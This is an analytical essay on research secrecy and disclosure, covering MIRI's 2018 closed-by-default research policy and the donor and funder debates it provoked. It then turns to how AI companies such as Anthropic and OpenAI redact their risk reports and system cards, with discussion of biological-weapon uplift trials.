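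The reply also leaves open when secrecy should end. Soares wrote that many insights near alignment are potentially relevant to capabilities "until proven harmless". If the uses of an idea are always hard to foresee, nobody can ever prove it harmless. However, he expected future staff to be better placed to decide what to share, and he wanted the findings to reach AI developers eventually.

The argument from haste is strongest if AGI is coming soon. Soares acknowledged that the argument from spillover is weaker in that case, because new ideas would have little time to influence how people build AI. He answered that MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if time was short. That is fair, but if AGI was close, secrecy would have added little safety, and the rule would have been justified only if it made the research faster.

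Soares wrote that MIRI researchers became less confused while writing their paper on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. In at least one case, then, explaining the work was part of the research, so an institute that does less of it may save time but understand its own ideas less well.

The evidence that privacy frees people to think consists of researchers' own reports, including Soares's. These reports are useful because researchers know best whether they feel inhibited. But a wider-ranging brainstorming session may not produce better results, and Soares did not compare work done in private with work done openly. The researchers also knew the purpose of the retreats, which may have influenced their reports. Still, it seems well supported that some people at MIRI disliked having to worry about publication and worked more happily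 without that worry.

Soares said he was not trying to give an argument that would persuade any rational person in his position to make the same choice, so it would be unfair to treat these objections as refuting a proof. But he also invited engineers to apply for jobs at MIRI in the same post. They could ask questions and attend workshops before committing, but otherwise had to decide whether to join based on his enthusiasm and a few general themes.

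### Reactions at the time

Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI was the first prominent research organization to stop openly publishing all of its findings. Its reporters had covered researchers' doubts about openness before, and called this the most extreme reaction they had seen. Computer scientists routinely posted their papers online for free, so the rule stood out more than it would have at a drug company.

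Axios also quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the step useful if only because it would generate data about its consequences. OpenAI's charter already said that it expected to publish less for reasons of safety and security, and Clark said it was in the early stages of doing so. His point about data is sensible, but a secret research programme produces such data only if the organization later reports how it went. Some reports did come out. For example, Duncan Sabien, looking back on MIRI's projects, wrote that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

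Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, in a post titled *On MIRI's new research directions*. The first comments were mostly friendly. Ben Pace, who had been thinking about how the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck learned to work alone, found the rule sensible for an institute that only wanted to make research progress, but a very bad strategy for outreach and for building up a field. David Manheim saw a parallel in biosecurity, where researchers avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain attacks for fear of giving someone the idea. He agreed that having to separate what one thinks from what one says is a real burden.

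Two commenters described problems the rule could cause for students. Donald Hobson pointed out that many future researchers were still students who would prepare for a career at MIRI by reading its published work. He suggested that MIRI post rough scraps once it was confident that a topic was safe, which would have answered the complaint that writing papers takes too long. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems of limited agency, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had, but he understood the decision and thought it might be beneficial.

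The discussion also included a little of the feedback MIRI was giving up. John Maxwell argued that MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" both for finding the best value of a mathematical function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Charlie Steiner doubted that any alternative to today's neural networks (the layered mathematical models behind modern AI) could be simple, since a program that recognizes cats has to be complicated in some way. Both may have been wrong, and MIRI's researchers may have already considered these points. But Maxwell and Steiner raised them from a few sentences of general description, and they could not take their criticism much further without the technical details.

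### Secrecy between colleagues

MIRI had also kept secrets from some of its own staff before it announced the rule. The main public account is by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, who published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* in October 2021. CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a group closely connected with MIRI that taught reasoning techniques. Taylor wrote that around 2017 MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI sooner, and that MIRI then became very secretive. She said many researchers worked on secret projects about which she learned almost nothing.

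By her account, MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

In a reply to her post, Soares wrote that he believed she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. He said he recognized some of the conversations she described and felt that she had misunderstood or misconstrued him. For instance, she had described him as saying that "we" must carry out a particular plan to save the world. He replied that he had meant humanity and had never had much confidence in that plan. He remembered regular miscommunications like this in the period before she left.

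Soares and Taylor also disagreed about how the rule on asking came about. In a later exchange, Soares recalled that the researchers themselves had wanted to do some closed work, and had then argued at length over whether even the list of people on a project should be private. He had told a group of them something like "come to me if you're having trouble", so that they would get back to their research. Taylor replied that she specifically remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above. She said that she had objected, that she thought MIRI might have changed the rule afterwards, and that not everyone remembered it. In both accounts, people at MIRI discussed hiding who worked on what, and an executive could act as a go-between. The accounts differ on whether this was an order or an offer of help, and MIRI has not published a document that would settle it.

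Readers of Taylor's post also disagreed about whether such a rule was excessive. Some called it self-defeating to stop the people who best understood the dangers of AI from talking to each other. Others replied that governments and military contractors routinely share secrets only with colleagues who need them. Conjecture later defended limits of this kind by saying that "trust does not scale", which is a good reason not to give everyone the technical details. Taylor's narrower objection was that a ban on asking hid only who had a secret project, and she thought nobody could learn much about AI from that. Researchers could have said that they were working on something secret. An organization might still want strict habits before it discovers anything dangerous, but it would have to weigh that against the research it loses.

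If Taylor's account is right, secrecy among MIRI's staff limited internal criticism, because researchers cannot look for mistakes in work they do not know about. It would also work against one of the reasons MIRI gave in 2018 for secrecy from the outside world, which was that it would let researchers share ideas with one another before worrying about the risks. Taylor had left by 2018, and her post does not show whether the internal secrecy continued.

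Much of her post concerns mental health. She had a psychotic break in October 2017, which by her account also involved psychedelic drugs. She suggested that being encouraged to think a blog post might destroy the world had contributed to her belief that she could destroy it herself. A psychiatrist who commented disputed her explanation of this and other breakdowns in the same social circle. He attributed them largely to the influence of a man who had once run MIRI, and to drugs, but admitted that he lacked hard evidence for some points. The man disagreed with him. The dispute was about what caused the breakdowns and has little bearing on her description of MIRI's secrecy rules.

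Taylor also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AGI would arrive, saying that a real conversation about it would make AGI arrive sooner. She thought AGI was further off than MIRI's leaders did, and by her account they tried hard to change her mind. Discouraging such an estimate is more troubling than withholding a technical result, because the belief that AGI might come soon was one of MIRI's reasons for haste, and therefore for the rule. Arguments against that belief were the criticism MIRI most needed to hear. After leaving, she published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was.

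## How MIRI's work was judged before and after the rule

Soares expected the rule to make it harder for donors to tell whether MIRI's work deserved support. This was already difficult, as MIRI's largest funder, the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, had found in 2016. Open Philanthropy, which counts AI risk among its main causes, made two general grants to MIRI before the rule and two after it. It publicly explained each one, so outsiders can see how its reasons for giving changed.

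### Four papers and a presentation

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Its staff had talked with MIRI for years and still found the research hard to assess. MIRI worked outside academia on questions that often belonged to no particular subfield, so few people were clearly qualified to judge the answers. Open Philanthropy asked for recent results, preferably by newer staff, and MIRI sent five that it considered especially noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem that logical induction addresses, and the fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

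Four technical advisors divided up MIRI's papers so that two of them read each one. The advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. At the end, the staff and advisors met for a day to compare impressions. Very little alignment research gets this much outside attention.

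The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One paper stood out as work that relatively few computer scientists could have done, and another got very mixed reviews. The advisors thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might have produced about as much in one to three years. They also doubted that the research would matter, and agreed strongly that it was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. AI has advanced through deep learning since then.

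Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It was unsure of its own assessment because MIRI had worked on these problems for years when hardly anyone else did. It also wanted to recognize MIRI's early part in explaining the alignment problem. Part of the money was compensation for the time senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support in two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

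MIRI had predicted this reaction, telling Open Philanthropy beforehand that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was true, a poor review would not show whether the research was good. Open Philanthropy could not think of a compelling alternative and went ahead with the review.

No outside academic reviewed the fifth result, on logical induction. MIRI had not yet written it up and asked for it to stay confidential while Open Philanthropy was looking for reviewers. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and wrote reviews. MIRI thought the result was more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy said it would remain very uncertain until it could examine a written version. MIRI's caution therefore reduced the credit it received for the result it was proudest of. Ben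 Pace later recalled reading that MIRI had taken almost six months to decide whether to disclose logical induction.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

After MIRI published the result, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety reviewed it for Open Philanthropy and was very positive. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Largely because of this review, it raised its support in October 2017 to $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

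Even after the review, the advisors' opinions on balance left Open Philanthropy skeptical of the research. It had become more confident only that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from other AI safety research. Publication made even this modest conclusion possible, since the same result had earned MIRI much less while it was confidential.

Dewey also set out his doubts in 2017. He put the chance that this line of research would prove very helpful at about 10%, partly because it had few strong supporters among AI researchers, including thoughtful ones who cared about the same risks. He admitted that this kind of evidence can mislead. MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, had also won few academic supporters, yet he thought it a significant step forward, mostly because of conversations with a very small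 number of philosophers who had studied it seriously. He published the essay despite its faults so that people outside his circle could correct him. By then MIRI had begun its new research programme, and outsiders could not write a comparable essay about it because they had nothing to read.

### The grants after the rule

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI after the rule in February 2019, three months after Soares's announcement. It wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee had set the amount by pooling its members' judgments. It added to the grant that November, and in April 2020 it made a much larger one, which it explained in almost the same words.

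| Grant | Amount | Main basis given in public |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Reviews of four papers and a presentation, with several other considerations |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | A very positive outside review of logical induction |
| February 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | A committee's pooled judgments |
| April 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | A committee's pooled judgments |

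MIRI kept its main funder after adopting the secrecy rule. Open Philanthropy's support rose from $1.25 million a year under the 2017 grant to almost $3.9 million a year under the 2020 grant alone. But the increase doesn't prove that the rule made no difference or that Open Philanthropy approved of it. MIRI's spending had grown from about $3.75 million in 2018 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, and Open Philanthropy had changed how it set the amounts. The good review of 2017 may still have influenced the later grants, which might have been larger or smaller without the rule.

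The published reasons changed more clearly than the amounts. In 2016 and 2017 a reader could learn which papers the reviewers had read and what they thought of them. Neither later explanation mentions a new review of the research. Both refer to pros and cons that Open Philanthropy had worked out before the secret programme had produced anything it could judge. Committee members may have known more in private, but outsiders could not find out what the committee based its judgment on.

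### Donors without inside access

Smaller donors could not commission a panel of professors, so some relied on a yearly review of AI safety organizations by a donor who writes as Larks and compares each group's published output with its budget. Larks was sympathetic to MIRI, having been a summer fellow there, made friends among its staff and donated to it for many years.

In the 2018 review, Larks wrote that MIRI had published essentially nothing that year apart from a few pieces such as "Embedded Agency". Secret research created a dilemma for donors. Refusing to fund work they could not read would push researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money, but funding anyone who claimed that important work had to stay secret would attract charlatans. MIRI's silence also had possible explanations besides danger. The researchers might have failed to produce anything worth publishing, they might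 be enjoying the belief that they had exciting secrets, or they might be hiding wrongdoing.

Larks considered three ways around this. Donors could trust researchers whose moral code they understood and whose honesty was beyond doubt, but Larks did not think staff at MIRI, or at many other organizations, met that standard. Large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else, but MIRI had not told Larks of any such arrangement. Staff might leak evidence of wrongdoing without leaking the dangerous ideas, but donors could only hope for this. Larks gave nothing to MIRI that year, citing the lack of disclosure and MIRI's large budget and reserves, and donated to a university research centre instead.

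Larks also knew of a 2010 case in which MIRI decided not to publish something for similar reasons. As far as Larks knew, MIRI had never released it, and perhaps everyone had forgotten it. Soares was content to leave such decisions to future staff, but they can't decide whether to publish work that nobody remembers.

A year later Larks's opinion had hardly changed. The review now added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed in their work, but that many talented, reclusive teams in history had spent years on something pointless. Larks also saw a sign of isolation in MIRI's public work. Two academic philosophers had criticized MIRI's decision theory, and Larks thought their criticisms mostly failed. But in Larks's view they had shown convincingly that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work they were arguing against.

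Ben Pace, one of the first people to comment on the rule in 2018, wrote that he had endorsed donating to MIRI for years without understanding its technical papers, because he had read its general arguments about AI and found them sound. He had never relied on outside experts to check MIRI's work, so he lost little when they no longer could. He also doubted that they had checked much when MIRI was open, since most academics and companies had ignored it. The few who had engaged, such as Christiano, had mainly said they did not see why the approach would work, and he could not imagine them becoming much more negative unless they could prove that it failed.

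Another participant pointed out that Open Philanthropy had paid people to evaluate the work, and had made a large grant because it liked the paper on logical induction. Pace agreed, but said this had not been a major factor in his own opinion of MIRI. The example is evidence against his claim that openness had added little checking. Open Philanthropy was only one funder, but its two reviews came to different conclusions, and the second was favourable because MIRI had published.

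Pace had better evidence on why MIRI was silent. MIRI had held back logical induction for months although the result was real, so its silence did not have to mean failure. Soares had also said that the new approach had solved the first version of tiling agents, an older problem about how an agent can trust its successors. MIRI had not published that solution, but Pace believed Soares and saw it as the same kind of progress MIRI had made before the rule.

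### How much silence should lower an estimate

Larks and Pace disagreed about how to read the absence of evidence, and a small calculation can make the disagreement more precise. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a donor initially gives a research programme a 0.3 probability of being productive, and that a productive programme gets a good review with probability 0.6 and an unproductive one with probability 0.2.

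The donor can then apply Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Productive programmes with good reviews account for 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 of all cases, and unproductive programmes with good reviews for 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. After a good review, the probability that the programme is productive is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14) = 0.56. The table gives the same calculation for a poor review and for two kinds of silence.

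| What the donor sees | Chance if productive | Chance if unproductive | Probability that it is productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good review | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| A poor review | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| Silence, which is equally likely either way | Same | Same | 0.30 |
| Silence, when 40% of productive groups and 10% of others release something | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

If a productive group would be just as silent as an unproductive one, the donor learns nothing from silence, and the estimate stays at 0.30. This is close to Pace's view. If productive groups usually find something they can safely release, silence is weak evidence that a group is unproductive, as Larks suspected, and the estimate falls to 0.22. A donor who supports any programme with at least one chance in four of being productive would give money at 0.30 and refuse at 0.22. Two reasonable donors can make opposite decisions because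 they differ on how often good research has a publishable part.

MIRI's silence was probably less damaging than the last row suggests, because MIRI had announced the rule in advance and the rule would have kept good results private too. If productive groups under such a rule release something only 20% of the time, the estimate falls only from 0.3 to 0.28. A donor also shouldn't lower the estimate again for each silent year, because a group with a policy of secrecy is silent every year for the same reason. With the numbers in the last row, treating three silent years as independent evidence would lower it from 0.3 to 0.11. MIRI's public papers from this period don't help much with the estimate, since MIRI said in 2020 that they were unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

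The main loss is the review, which would move the donor's estimate to either 0.56 or 0.18, a difference the donor could act on. Without it, the estimate stays near where it started, and the donor can't tell a programme that deserves more money from one that deserves none.

Reviews can also mislead. If MIRI was right that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, then a poor review was about as likely in both cases and should have left the estimate at 0.3. A favorable review is weaker evidence if the funder kept asking until somebody was impressed. With three independent reviewers, at least one will be impressed 94% of the time if the programme is productive and 49% of the time if it is not. Someone who learns only that one reviewer liked the work should raise the estimate to 0.45, not 0.56. Open Philanthropy disclosed that its other advisors remained skeptical on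 balance, so its readers could adjust for this.

### The failure in 2020

Donors also had MIRI's reports about itself as evidence. In December 2019 MIRI said that its new research was making steady progress but that the concrete results so far were disappointing. Larks gave this little weight, thinking that such reports mostly reflect how optimistic or sales-minded an organization is. Pace thought a mildly negative report was unlikely to be a sales tactic. He added that without the report he would have worried about learning, years later, that MIRI had long thought the research was doomed.

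MIRI (2020) announced that its leaders had become more pessimistic about the research they had started in 2017. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This was partly because they thought AGI might come too soon for research moving so slowly to matter. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to different experiments.

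Soares did not know why MIRI's research had failed. He named three possible causes: MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals from elsewhere, so the failure did not bring them closer to other researchers' views.

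MIRI deserves credit for saying this plainly and without being asked, when few outsiders could have discovered it. Its 2019 and 2020 reports were more useful to donors than its silence, and Pace was right to take the 2019 report seriously. But Larks's simplest explanation, that MIRI had little to show, turned out to be closer to the truth than the idea that it was hiding important results. Open Philanthropy's largest grant came about eight months before the announcement. This does not prove the grant was a mistake, because it paid for general support, and a funder can reasonably back a risky project that then fails.

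MIRI was still publishing other research. In 2020 it highlighted Garrabrant's new framework for thinking about agents, and work by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel on how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be false. A journal also published a revised paper by Kosoy on estimating answers that take too much computation to find exactly. The paper appears to be based on the draft that had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers four years earlier. Outsiders can follow that idea from a doubtful draft to a journal article, but all they know about the secret project is that MIRI announced it and that it failed.

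### A donor asks for a list

MIRI did not need to win over small donors for some time after that. It ran no formal fundraiser between 2019 and the end of 2025, which *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) attributes to major support in 2020 and 2021 and to its reduced ambitions in alignment research. When it asked for money again, a reader of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, posted on a forum about effective charity, asked what earlier donations had bought.

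The reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and its budget over several years. If some projects were too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested, MIRI could still describe the others and give their costs. For the dangerous ones, it could give the hours worked, the general type of project and whether it was still active. The request was careful, because MIRI could disclose almost all of this without explaining any of its ideas.

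Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, replied that people made too much of the fear of hazards. He said this fear had led MIRI to adopt its closed-by-default stance years before, but it wasn't why MIRI published no exhaustive list. MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without having to justify every one. Some donors were happy to fund that, while others wanted to buy a specific known product, and he thought the second group should give MIRI less.

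His answer is honest, but it shifts the explanation from safety to flexibility, which an organization could cite to withhold almost any record of how it spent its money. Another reader pressed him on this, writing that many charities change direction and still explain to funders which projects succeeded, which failed, and what funders can learn from this about the team.

Sabien then named two clear successes, the Agent Foundations research and the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025. He also named the failed research push, an ambitious project with many people working on a speculative idea, which he still thought had been absolutely the right bet. A project can be worth trying even if it fails, but to judge whether this one was, an outsider would need to know roughly what chance of success MIRI had given it and how much it cost. MIRI spent about $17 million from 2018 to 2020,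 and the programme was its largest focus, but MIRI did not say how much of the money went to it. Sabien also wrote that MIRI's predictions about whether its projects would work seemed pretty well calibrated. He gave no record of them, and Garrabrant's published forecasts for 2018 had tended to be too high.

Readers can dispute his other examples. Open Philanthropy's reviewers were far less impressed by Agent Foundations than he was, and anyone with the training can read the papers and judge the work themselves.

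Sabien and Soares may have been describing different failures. Sabien dated the push to 2020 and 2021. MIRI's documents say the research began in 2017 and had largely failed by December 2020, and a later strategy update says MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, with only small-scale support for the older programmes. Sabien may have misremembered the dates, meant the last and most intense phase of the work, or had another project in mind. Outsiders could check this if MIRI had published a list of its projects.

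MIRI still publishes very little about the withheld work. In July 2026, the history on its website had one sentence about trying engineering-heavy research from 2017 and another about growing pessimism in 2020. There was no mention of the secrecy rule or of any release of the programme's findings. Sabien has remarked that MIRI adopted its stance "years ago", but it is unclear from this whether the rule still applies.

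Donors do not seem to have been put off. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 people gave $1.8 million, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, matched with $1.6 million. An anonymous donor then added $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. However, this money was for MIRI's public campaign, since technical research had stopped being its main focus around 2022, as MIRI (2025) told donors. Donors can read the campaign's output, such as a book or a treaty proposal, before deciding whether to give again.

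### Whether critics could have caught it sooner

Outsiders could already raise the most general objection to the secret programme, that a replacement for gradient descent would have to compete with the method the whole industry was improving. Open Philanthropy's advisors had made a related point about the older research in 2016, and Charlie Steiner had raised a similar doubt about the new programme in 2018. MIRI's leaders knew that the difficulties were obvious and went ahead anyway, so hearing the same objection from more people would probably not have changed their minds.

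Outsiders might have done more with the technical details. They could have checked the code to see whether MIRI had built its experiments badly, and looked for a counterexample to the theory. These tests would help to separate Soares's three explanations, which he could not choose between even after several years on the project. But someone would have had to do the work. Open Philanthropy had found only one external reviewer with the right background for one of the 2016 papers, even though it was paying for the reviews. Pace's observation that hardly anyone engaged with MIRI's published research applies here too.

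My own estimate would be an improvement of months rather than years.

 

MIRI's staff were disappointed with the results by December 2019 and stopped making the project their main effort a year later, which is not slow for a research programme. The year in between was the most expensive, with the whole institute spending more than $7.4 million. At the start of that year, a confidential reviewer, like Dewey and Christiano for logical induction, could have asked what result would persuade MIRI to stop.

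Secrecy probably did more harm after the failure than before it. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, another group should try again with better engineers, but not if the theory was wrong. Researchers elsewhere can't tell which happened, so they may repeat the attempt for years, a waste that Soares foresaw in 2018. Soares still has hope in the theory, which gives MIRI some reason to keep the technical details private, since an idea that might still work might also still be dangerous. That is a much weaker reason to withhold what the reader asked for in 2025, because MIRI has already announced that the programme existed and failed. A page of dates, staff numbers and missed milestones wouldn't describe any method, and it would at least show whether Soares and Sabien were talking about the same project.

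## Unpublished risk assessments at AI companies

Unlike MIRI's secret programme, which concerned ideas that nobody was using yet, the unpublished evidence at AI companies concerns systems that millions of people use. The companies ask the public to accept their judgment that these systems are safe enough, and they publish some of that evidence. With each major model, OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, release a "system card", a long document on the tests they ran and the dangers they looked for. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published Risk Reports, which cover its models together, including some that only its own staff use.

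These documents have mattered more since Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rulebook for its most dangerous technology. Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a July revision, that if one careful company paused, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now offers public safety goals and Risk Reports that explain why it thinks going ahead is justified. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the drafting welcomed the Risk Reports and wrote that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, called the reports valuable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* but pointed out that they still rely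 largely on self-reporting. Outsiders now have these reports in place of the earlier commitment, and how useful the reports are to them depends on what Anthropic leaves out.

### From threat model to public statement

Anthropic's work on biology shows the steps most clearly. It starts with a threat model, an account of how its AI might contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic has two threat models for biological and chemical weapons, one in which people with modest resources use a model to make a known weapon and one in which a better-funded team creates a new one. It publishes both, along with its reasons for worrying about them, and plans to share the most worrying specific routes with policymakers.

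Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers tests of the company's models using automated question sets, long conversations in which biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte probed for dangerous help, and an "uplift" trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than without one. The report includes the scores and a brief description of each test, but not the questions, the grading rubric or the conversations.

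Anthropic next compares the results with a threshold. Any model about as capable as Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, must have ASL-3 safeguards, the stronger of two sets. These include classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. The company also rates each threat in words, such as "very low but not negligible".

In-house experts draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide whether development continues. Afterwards, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, receive the report and the internal criticism. The public gets a redacted report without the criticism.

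OpenAI has a similar process under its *Preparedness Framework*. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for some danger needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Staff present the evidence in internal reports on capabilities and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, which top management can reject. OpenAI promises to publish its findings with each frontier release. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, it treated all three new models as High for biological and chemical risk.

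| Step | What the public can read | What stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The kinds of harm and why the company fears them | The most worrying specific routes |
| Tests | Scores and short descriptions | Questions, grading rubrics and conversations |
| Judgment | The threshold and the verdict | OpenAI's full internal reports; colleagues' criticism of Anthropic's drafts |
| Publication | A system card or Risk Report | Passages the company has cut |

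An outsider with this material can check whether the verdict follows from the scores, but it is much harder to tell whether the tests were any good. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, makes the same complaint about OpenAI. It says the framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves and commits the company to little because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

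### Danger and trade secrets

Anthropic's policy gives a non-exhaustive list of four grounds for redaction: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The public safety ground concerns information hazards, and the intellectual property ground is commercial. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction and to try to give a brief reason, so readers can sometimes tell which of the two applies.

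In the biology part of the February report, every reason given for a redaction concerns safety. Anthropic cut passages on how it vets customers who may use its models without the classifiers, on its rewards for people who find ways around them, and on its monitoring of criminal forums. It also removed one whole section on safeguards. These cuts are plausible, since anyone trying to get past a filter would want to know how it works. But one item in a list of changes to the safeguards reads only "Redacted", with no reason given, and so does an appendix on the contents page.

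Withholding information for commercial reasons can also remove safety evidence. The withheld information can include training methods, and whether a model has picked up dangerous goals depends largely on how the company trained it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents, found in his *Anthropic Risk Report* that many claims about misaligned goals in Anthropic's August report were hard for an outsider to evaluate. Both claims he singled out rest on Anthropic's experience with particular training processes. The details a skeptic would need to check such claims are also the ones a competitor would learn most from.

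Anthropic's answer is that at least 200 of its employees receive the final report unredacted, and staff may object if they think the public version misleads. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. This makes outright deception harder, because 200 people can't easily keep a scandal quiet. But these readers all work for Anthropic and may share its assumptions, so this isn't outside scrutiny. The policy requires a full review by outside evaluators if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has passed its threshold for automated research and that the redactions are significant. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review, public or private, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report.

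### The warnings of 2023

When Anthropic first warned about biological risks from AI, it published much less than it did later. In July 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI models could already supply some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He said that, by a straightforward extrapolation, they might supply all of them within two to three years. Anthropic had studied the question with biosecurity experts for about six months. It briefed officials and described the project in a short post, *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, but withheld the detailed findings because it considered them sensitive.

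Critics objected that nobody could assess such a claim. *Propaganda or Science*, a November 2023 review of the evidence on AI and bioterrorism by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, found too little in Anthropic's post for a reader to evaluate the claim. The warning still had consequences, because legislators were then discussing whether to restrict AI models that anyone can download.

The hazard argument is strong for the experts' conversations with the model, which might have contained usable instructions, but weak for other facts critics would want, such as how many people took part, how they judged an answer dangerous, and whether anyone had compared the model with an ordinary search engine. Anthropic has since published facts of this kind. Its February 2026 report states that a control group in the uplift trial could use the internet but not Claude, and gives both groups' scores. If Anthropic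 had made such a comparison in 2023, it could probably have published the result safely, and if it had not, the critics were right to doubt how much the study could show.

### A trial that anyone can argue with

The best public test of the claim came from outside the AI companies' own safety documents. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled the work needed to produce a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%).

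This was early in the period Amodei's extrapolation pointed to, and AI help had made no visible difference to who finished. But finishing was so rare that a trial of this size could not rule out a large effect. By a rough calculation, it would detect a true doubling of the completion rate only about three times in ten. The other results are weak evidence that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' pooled estimate was that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small hindrance and a serious boost.

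The trial also can't settle claims about later models. Participants used systems from mid-2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released several more capable generations since. Novices may also have become better at using AI. The trial did not test trained biologists, who matter most for the threat of new weapons. Neither the trial nor the 2023 warning proves whether the 2026 models are harmless or dangerous.

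Hong and colleagues showed how much a study of this subject can reveal without helping anyone make a weapon. They registered their plan in advance and published their design, group sizes and success rates, so critics can point to the four successes in one group against five in the other.

Anthropic's own uplift trial tested written plans, so its result does not necessarily conflict with this one. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times. A model could help people write much better plans without helping them carry one out. Experts disagree about how much laboratory skill people can acquire only by practice, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the two trials together suggest that such skill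 matters a good deal.

### What the 2026 verdicts rest on

Opus 4 fell just short of Anthropic's threshold for the trial, an uplift of 2.8 times. The company applied the stronger safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them. The report gives a margin of 13 percentage points on the 63% score, which alone puts the uplift anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0 times.

Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. The sessions with Deloitte's experts also date from Opus 4. New models already get the strongest safeguards, so Anthropic saves its expensive trials for weaker models, where the results could change the decision. For outsiders assessing the newest model's danger, the most informative evidence was therefore at least one model generation old. The newer scores come from automated tests on which the best models had already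 passed Anthropic's threshold, and a test that models pass easily can't show how much more dangerous the next one is. Anthropic conceded that it had "significant uncertainty" about the real level of risk.

Its verdict on new kinds of weapon shifted during the year in a way that readers can follow only in part:

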